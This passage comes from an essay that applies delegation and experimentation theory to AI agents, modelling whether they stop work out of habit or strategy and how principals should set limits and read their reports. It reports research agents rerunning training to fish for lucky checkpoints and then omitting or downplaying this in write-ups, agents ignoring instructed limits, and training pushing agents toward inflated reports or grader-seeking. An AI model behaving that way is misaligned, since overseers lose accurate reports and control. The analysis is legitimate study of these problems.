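The experiment that follows is likewise a design. It adapts the base example so that the agent's patience doesn't affect the result. Halac, Kartik and Liu, in *Contests for Experimentation*, analyse a project that needs only one success, worth v, and costs c per unit of time. It pays to continue as long as pλv is at least c, so the agent should stop when its belief falls to

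p = c/(λv).

Neither the discount rate nor the time remaining appears in this formula. Without a success the belief can only fall, so an agent that has reached the cutoff has nothing to gain later. The stopping time is

τ = (1/λ) [ ln(θ/(1 − θ)) + ln η ], with η = (λv − c)/c.

Let λ = 0.5 as before, c = 1 and v = 38. The cutoff is then 1/19, and an agent that starts with even odds stops at time 5.78, as in the base example. If one unit of time is ten commands, a good project has about a 5% chance of success with each command, and the agent should give up after about 58 commands without success.

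In the box puzzle of Ding and colleagues, the prompt can state both the odds and the penalty for checking, but changing the size of the prize would not test whether an agent acts on value. Each check shrinks the prize by a fixed proportion, so doubling the prize would double the payoff from checking and from committing alike, and a perfectly rational agent would behave the same way. A test of value needs a penalty that doesn't grow with the prize.

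The experiment should run the agent with three versions of the prompt. The first describes the project and gives no objective. The second states the value and cost in points and asks for the highest score. The third tells the agent to stop when the chance that the project is good falls below 1/4, which happens at time 2.20. If the agent understands the third prompt and reports the right belief but still works until time 5.78, it has a bias that the principal can't remove by instruction.

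In the table, all three kinds of agent begin with a stopping time of 5.78. The last column gives the average for an agent that acts from habit in half its runs and from its own preference in the rest.

| Change | Preference of its own | Instructed objective | Habit | Half habit, half preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior falls from 0.5 to 0.25 | 3.58 | 3.58 | 5.78 | 4.68 |
| Success scores 19 points, not 38, but brings about the same result | 5.78 | 4.28 | 5.78 | 5.78 |
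| Success brings a result the agent values half as much, for the same points | 4.28 | 5.78 | 5.78 | 5.03 |
| Each unit of work costs twice as much | 4.28, if the agent cares about the cost | 4.28, if the score counts the cost | 5.78 | 5.03 |
| Time limit rises from 10 to 20 | 5.78 | 5.78 | 5.78, or later if the habit is to use up the time | 5.78 or later |
| Prompt gives no objective | 5.78 | No prediction | 5.78 | 5.78 |
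| Success becomes worthless at time 3, in points and in fact | 3 | 3 | 5.78 | 4.39 |

The second and third rows separate a preference from an instruction, but the third may be hard to use. Promising models outcomes they preferred didn't improve their writing, so an agent might ignore the change even if it responds to other kinds of incentives. The prompt without an objective can also mislead, because a helpful assistant will probably guess what the user wants, and that guess can look like the agent's own preference.

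The time limit is informative because here, unlike in Guo's original project, a rational agent should ignore any limit that comes after it would have stopped anyway. If raising such a limit makes the agent work longer, the agent is responding to the limit itself.

For the last row, the researcher could place a notice in the agent's files saying that a rival has already published the result and that a success would now earn no points. The notice shouldn't tell the agent to stop, since stopping would then show only obedience. As a control, other runs should get an equally long notice about an irrelevant publication. The researcher could then ask a copy of the agent what a success is worth, so as not to disturb the original. To change what the work leads to without changing what a success is worth, she could keep the reward the same and write in the notice that a faulty instrument makes success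 impossible. An agent relying on stored predictions might respond to the notice about the rival but not to the one about the instrument.

A success ends a run before the agent has decided to stop, so the researcher can measure stopping times only in projects she knows to be bad. The agent can't tell a bad project from a good one that hasn't succeeded yet, so it should behave the same way in both until the good one succeeds. If stopping times vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of 3, then 50 runs on bad projects at each of the priors 0.25 and 0.75 would measure the slope on the odds to within about 0.5, which is enough to tell a slope of 2 from 1, and 1 from zero.

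Varying the success rate λ provides a further check. Halac, Kartik and Liu point out in *Contracts for Experimentation* that a higher λ can make the best stopping time either later or earlier, because it makes work more productive but also makes a lack of success stronger evidence that the project is bad. With v = 38, c = 1 and even odds, the agent should stop at 4.11 when λ is 0.06, 10.30 when it is 0.1, 5.78 when it is 0.5 and 3.61 when it is 1. A simple rule such as "work longer on harder projects" wouldn't produce this rise and fall.

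### When the causes are mixed

The average stopping time may not show how a habit and a preference combine. At a prior of 0.1, the half-and-half agent in the table would stop at about 3.6 on average, but half of its runs would end at 1.39 and half at 5.78. An agent that blended the two influences within each run could have the same average, with every run ending close to it. The researcher therefore needs to look at all the stopping times, not just the slope through their averages.

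Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, built agents of the second kind to imitate everyday human behaviour. Each possible action gets a score,

U = w_G Q + w_H H,

where Q is how well the action serves the current goal, H is the strength of the habit, and the weights add up to 1. The agent takes the action with the highest score. Because the habits are part of the design, these agents are no evidence that training produces habits, but the formula shows how a habit could escape detection.

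Suppose that after devaluation, continuing has a goal value of 0 and a habit strength of 1, while stopping has a goal value of 0.4 and no habit behind it. If both weights are 0.5, the agent continues, because continuing scores 0.5 and stopping scores 0.2. If the weight on habit is 0.2 and the weight on goal value is 0.8, stopping scores 0.32 and continuing scores 0.2, so the agent stops and passes the devaluation test even though it still has the habit. The habit would still affect closer decisions. For example, if stopping had a goal value of only 0.2, it would score 0.16, and the agent would continue. To find weak habits, a researcher should therefore also lower the value of success in small steps and look for an agent that consistently stops later than its payoffs in other tasks would predict.

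## What delegation results survive when continuing is a habit

Nobody has yet run the devaluation experiment on a language-model agent, so a principal who delegates today doesn't know whether her agent continues from habit. She can still work out how much the answer matters. Take the base example and replace the strategic agent with one that works on the project until a fixed time T, whatever its prior, unless somebody stops it. The principal's gain over safe work depends on how long the agent works and not on why, so the earlier formula still applies. With her η of 1, the gain is

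θ(1 − e^(−(r+λ)T)) − (1 − θ)(1 − e^(−rT)).

As before, the project carries on after a success.

### A limit on an agent that never quits

Suppose the prior is 0.3. The principal would stop at 1.89 and gain about 0.083. A strategic agent left to itself works until 4.09, which still leaves her with 0.039. An agent in the habit of working until 10 leaves her with −0.143, so she would have done better to keep it on safe work.

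The limit in Guo's cutoff rule, 5.78 here, stops a habitual agent as surely as a strategic one. But with a prior of 0.3, it only reduces the principal's loss, leaving her with a payoff of −0.017. The limit can be this late because pessimistic agents are expected to stop earlier on their own, which a habitual agent doesn't do.

With all priors equally likely, the limit of 5.78 raises the principal's average gain from 0.329 to 0.330 if the agent is strategic, and from 0.183 to 0.265 if it works until time 10 out of habit. The limit helps far more with the habitual agent, which the theory doesn't describe, but it is too late for that agent. The best limit would be 3.58, the time the principal would choose if she knew nothing about θ, and it would give her 0.291. A compulsory stopping time would give her the same, because the two rules are identical for an agent that never quits early. As under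 the cutoff rule, poor projects get too much work and the best ones too little, but the dividing line moves from a prior of 0.75 to 0.5.

The argument for time consistency also fails, because it relied on the pessimists having quit by time 3.58. A habitual agent would still be working then regardless, so the principal learns nothing from its persistence. She therefore puts the chance that the project is good at 1/7 instead of 22%, and wants to stop at once. If she mistook habit for confidence and waited until time 5.78, she would put that chance at 14% when the true figure was 5%.

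Extensions of the deadline survive intact, because the extra time that a success buys depends only on how often good and bad projects succeed.

A limit can't correct a habit of stopping early. An agent that always quits at 1 gives the principal an average of 0.178, slightly less than an agent that always runs to 10 does. She would have to restart the agent or impose a minimum.

### Asking an agent that has nothing to gain by lying

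If the principal asks for the agent's prior and sets the stopping time she prefers for each answer, a strategic agent with a prior of 0.3 claims 0.5625 to get its own preferred stopping time of 4.09. A habitual agent has no preferred stopping time, so it has no such reason to lie. If its reports are honest and calibrated, meaning that 30% of the projects it rates at 0.3 turn out to be good, the principal stops it at 1.89 and gains the full 0.083. She gets 0.354 on average over all priors.

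The principal can get more from an agent that continues out of habit than any contract without payments could get from a strategic agent. She needs incentive compatibility only for an agent that lies whenever it gains from lying, so she can drop the reporting constraint for the habitual agent.

An agent may also exaggerate out of habit. Suppose it triples its odds every time, perhaps because training rewarded confident answers. With a prior of 0.3, it claims the same 0.5625 as the strategic agent, so the principal can't tell from one report which kind of agent she has. The two differ once she corrects for the exaggeration by dividing the reported odds by three. The habitual agent then gets 1.89, while a strategic agent that knows about the correction claims 0.794 and still gets 4.09. If she divides by nine, the strategic agent claims 0.920. A secret correction would work on the strategic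 agent only until it noticed.

The table shows the principal's average gain under several rules, when all priors are equally likely and the habit is to work until 10.

| Rule | Strategic agent | Habit, honest reports | Habit, odds always tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.329 | 0.183 | 0.183 |
| Limit of 5.78 | 0.330 | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| Limit of 3.58 | 0.321 | 0.291 | 0.291 |
| Time set by the report | 0.329 | 0.354 | 0.329 |
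| Time set by the report, up to 5.78 | 0.330 | 0.352 | 0.330 |
| Time set by the report, after dividing its odds by three | 0.329 | 0.315 | 0.354 |

If the principal can't use reports and thinks a strategic and a habitual agent equally likely, her best single limit is about 4.1. She does better by asking the agent and capping its answer at 5.78. A strategic agent will report whatever gets it the time it wants, up to the cap, so the outcome is the same as under the cutoff rule. With an honest habitual agent, she gets nearly the best outcome she could.

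This rule needs reports that vary with the truth and a cap that suits the agent's bias. An agent that reports 0.9 for every project would always work until the cap, for an average gain of 0.265. In the base example, trusting a strategic agent reduces the principal's payoff only slightly because the agent's bias is mild. If its η were 27, the principal would get only 0.229 by letting its reports set the time without a cap, but still about 0.29 with a limit of 3.58.

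To correct the agent's reports, she first has to measure their error on projects whose quality she already knows. Suppose the agent rated 100 such projects at 0.5625 and 30 of them were good. Her estimate of the right stopping time for the next project with that rating would typically be off by about 0.4 units, much less than the 2.20 she is trying to remove. But the correction's accuracy depends on how closely the next project matches those projects. If the agent reports honestly on a new kind of project, dividing its odds by three turns a true 0.3 into 0.125. That is below her cutoff of 1/7, so she never starts a project worth 0.083 to her.

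### What research agents write about their own work

In two recent experiments, AI agents did research and wrote it up, and the write-ups can be partly compared with the facts. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique that could match one from a recent paper the models hadn't seen. Fable's technique brought no improvement. By a generous count, Sol's achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but this fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared equal training times and excluded what the task didn't allow.

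The write-ups made the results look better than they were. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets a useless method score well by luck. The transcripts show that both recognised this, and Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the methods at length but barely acknowledged the existing work those methods were based on. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, also built on a known technique without mentioning it.

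The reports in the second experiment erred in the other direction. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' reports and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer complained that heavy hedging obscured what the agent had found. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them when their experiments failed. The researchers read the logs and code and found no significant reward hacking.

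These agents also had a separate copy of the model review their drafts. It never recommended acceptance, but it mostly returned a "weak reject" where the human experts saw a clear reject. A principal could correct for this leniency, but the corrected verdicts would be informative only if the reviewer can recognise good work. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so nobody knows whether it can or whether it rejects everything.

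GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both experiments. In the first, it left its reruns out of the write-up. In the second, it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result in one repeat of one of the two research questions. The set-ups differed in many ways, but a principal who fitted a correction to Sol's reports in the first experiment would have been misled by it in the second.

Either strategy or habit could explain why the reports differed. The first task asked for a score above a baseline and the second for a paper that would satisfy expert reviewers, so a strategic agent might have inflated its results in the first and been candid in the second, where reviewers could catch it. But an agent with different habits for chasing scores and for writing papers would have done the same. Even if the agent knew that reruns inflate a score, it may not have been acting strategically,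 because an agent can recognise a flaw and still carry on with a trained routine. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating, confused or incoherent. Repeating the first task and telling the agent, in half the runs, that the principal will halve any improvement it claims would help distinguish the explanations. A strategic agent would claim more in those runs.

The second experiment also shows agents stopping when they had reason to continue. Both Opus agents finished with more than half their usage budget unspent, although their own reviewer was still rejecting the drafts. They couldn't keep the remainder, so an agent that wanted acceptance and thought it possible should have continued. They may have judged the papers hopeless. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the failures in these runs reflect poor judgment, a lack of creativity or a failure to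 revise first conclusions. None of these explanations is a preference about how long to work.

### Contracts that pay and contracts that wait

Other results in delegation theory depend even more on the agent's motives. In Halac and colleagues' model, the agent has no interest in the project's success and works only for money. In each period, it secretly chooses whether to work, at cost c, or shirk. If it works on a good project, it succeeds with probability λ, which depends on its ability, known only to the agent.

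One of their best contracts sells the project to the agent for an up-front fee and promises to buy a success back at a price that rises over time. In the last period, the agent works only if the bonus b satisfies

pλb ≥ c.

If λ is 0.2 and c is 1, the bonus must be at least 10 when the agent believes the project has an even chance of being good, and at least 20 once that belief falls to 1/4. Earlier bonuses must also discourage the agent from putting off the effort. Another version pays the agent in advance and charges it a growing penalty for each period without a success, much as a publisher can reclaim an advance from an author who never finishes the book.

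An agent that continues out of habit will work whether the bonus is 20, 10 or nothing, so the principal can save the money. She can also avoid ending projects too early. Halac and colleagues prove that she typically does this to a low-ability agent, because giving that agent a longer contract would force her to pay a high-ability one more. This distortion arises only when both ability and effort are hidden. Hidden effort isn't a problem with an agent that works for as long as she allows, so she can give each agent the efficient amount of time, provided that she can find out its ability. If the habit is to waste time on pointless checks, though, a bonus won't change that either. For payments to matter, she would have to use them as the reward in training, as Sreenivas and Larson did.

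Escobar and Zhang (2021), in *Delegating learning*, study a principal who relies on the agent to report what it learns. Both start with the same belief about a possible investment. The agent waits for a signal, which only it can see, that reveals whether the investment is good. The agent wants to invest at once, but the principal wants to wait for good news. If she invested as soon as the agent reported good news, it would report good news immediately, even if it had none. She therefore commits to a delay after any such report, and the delay is shorter the later the report comes. In Guo's model a success is public, so nobody has to wait after one.

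For example, suppose a good investment earns the principal 3 and the agent 12, and a bad one loses each of them 1. The initial probability that the investment is good is 0.5, the discount rate is 0.1, and the signal arrives at a rate of 0.5 if the investment is good and 0.1 if it is bad. After 1.73 units of time without a signal, the agent itself prefers to wait for good news, so no delay is necessary from then on. Working backwards from that point gives a required delay of 1.49 units for a report at the start and 0.61 for a report at time 1.

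These delays reduce the principal's expected payoff from 1.25 to about 1.18. If the agent reports good news only when it has some, she can drop the delays and get 1.25. But if the agent claims good news at the start out of habit, whether or not it has any, the delay doesn't deter it. She then invests 1.49 units late without any information and gets 0.86, less than the 1 she would have gotten by investing immediately without consulting the agent. With such an agent, she needs to check the evidence herself.

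Escobar and Zhang add that their results keep the same general form if the principal is at least as patient as the agent. If the agent is more patient, the best contract includes some randomness. Since nobody has measured how an AI agent discounts its own work, a principal would struggle to know which kind of contract to use.

### Limits, outside rules and retraining

A hard limit stops an agent whatever its reasons for continuing, but only if the software enforces it. Kirgis and colleagues wrote rules into their agents' instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be. The agents acknowledged the exploration rules early in the run but later ignored them, and both papers ran over the page limit. An overall limit also leaves the agent to decide how to use its time and money. One agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours, settled on a negative result and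 never changed course, although it had 110 hours left. When the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol in software that restarted it whenever it stopped early, it spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

An outside stopping rule can do better than a fixed limit if it uses some information about the project. Suppose a reviewer, human or automatic, can only sort projects into a better half and a worse half. The principal could then stop the worse half at 1.39 and the better half at 5.78. Her average gain would be 0.330, as much as she gets under the cutoff rule from a strategic agent with perfect knowledge of its prior. Even crude outside judgment can therefore replace the self-restraint that a habitual agent lacks. However, if she trusts the reviewer completely and its mistakes are random, it has to sort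 78% of the projects correctly to beat a single limit of 3.58. Kirgis and colleagues report from their other work that frontier models are still poor at telling whether they have succeeded at a task, so a second model may not make a good enough reviewer.

Retraining targets the habit itself, and it worked better on the coding model Qwen3.6-27B than telling the model to stop. But the principal then depends on the new habit carrying over to her project. The same model kept working much longer in one scaffold than in another, so she can't assume that a stopping habit learned in one scaffold will carry over to another. Further training may also undo the change. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, on the grounds that developers need to address the root cause. If the original reward still favours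 long runs, developers may have to retrain against them after every further round of training.

Training can also turn a habit into something that behaves like a strategy. Suppose a developer trains an agent under the rule that lets its report set its working time, and rewards successes. Runs that begin with an inflated report last longer and succeed more often, so training reinforces inflated reports. This can happen without the agent wanting to deceive anyone, and no single run shows it adjusting to the rule. But over many rounds its reports move towards those of a strategic agent, and every correction the developer adds will become outdated. The principal can therefore drop the reporting constraint only as long as nobody trains the agent's reports under her contract.

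Training might also give the agent a new aim. To test for this, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning. They used invented documents to teach each version what its grader preferred and what another authority, such as users or the law, preferred. They then measured whether more reinforcement learning made the model side with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not replicate the effect. Such a shift may depend on the model or its training, so a principal would need to repeat the test on the agent she uses. In the meantime, a cap on reported times protects her if the agent changes.

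### Whether the theory carries over

Some economists would expect anyone who thinks AI agents are radically different from other agents to show why. Robin Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, on Overcoming Bias, responds to the fear that more capable AI agents would take so much for themselves that people would end up worse off. It argues that the large literature on agency doesn't show smarter agents to be more troublesome, other things being equal. The models in that literature typically assume perfectly rational agents, yet the losses are limited. Hanson suggested that a twelve-year-old monarch would probably not do worse by choosing cleverer ministers.

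The base example partly supports Hanson, because the principal loses the most from an agent that falls short of the theory's standard of rationality. A perfectly rational agent left entirely free gives her 0.329, while one that runs to 10 without calculating anything gives her 0.183.

But the comparison also shows how far the theory's advice depends on its assumptions. Replacing optimisation with habit, and changing nothing else, moved the best limit from 5.78 to 3.58, removed the case for leaving the agent free and reversed the argument that its reports need policing. Changing the direction of the agent's bias had already eliminated time consistency. The objection that an assumption is unrealistic matters here because the assumption is specific, experiments can test it, and the principal's choice of contract depends on the result. As a general complaint it carries little weight, since it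 can be made against any theory. Hanson's argument is about the likely size of the losses from delegation, and it gives the principal much less help in deciding where to put a deadline.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, questions the assumption that AI agents are self-interested. Evidence that they pursue interests of their own is limited, though growing, and without such interests bonuses and penalties would not motivate them. Developers could try to build self-interest in, but this would create the conflict that contracts exist to manage. Kolt adds that problems with AI agents often stem from competence rather than motivation, as when a customer service agent misstates a policy because the situation is unfamiliar.

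In the base example, a wrong estimate of the odds is easy to confuse with a difference in payoffs. Starting from an even prior, an agent that shares the principal's payoffs but overestimates the odds threefold works until 5.78, just like the agent that values success more than she does. She should correct the first agent's estimate, because a contract designed for the other agent would leave it wrong.

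An agent without self-interest isn't necessarily loyal to its user. Private companies build the most advanced agents, and Kolt warns that these may serve somebody other than the user. A company that charges by the token earns more when its agents run for longer, whatever the agents themselves want. If it trained them to keep going, their habit would benefit the company much as a strategic preference for continuing would, and the company could change the habit when customers adapted to it. The principal would then be dealing with a strategic company, even though the agent itself isn't strategic.

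A standard defence of unrealistic assumptions in economics, usually associated with Milton Friedman, is that a model only has to predict what people do, not describe how they decide. A good billiards player shoots as if he had worked out the angles, and a trained agent might likewise stop as if it had worked out Guo's formula. An agent that had only habits, but had learned them on a wide enough range of projects, could quit at 1.39 when its prior is 0.1 and at 5.78 when its prior is 0.5. The principal could then safely leave it free within the limit, and the strategic model would predict its stopping times perfectly.

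The defence is weaker for predictions about how the agent responds to a new contract. If the agent had always reported its priors to people who didn't use them, its habits would give it no reason to exaggerate when the principal began setting its working time by its reports. Yet the model that had correctly predicted all its stopping times would now predict that it reports 0.5625 when its prior is 0.3, and the principal would tighten the contract to prevent exaggeration that wasn't occurring.
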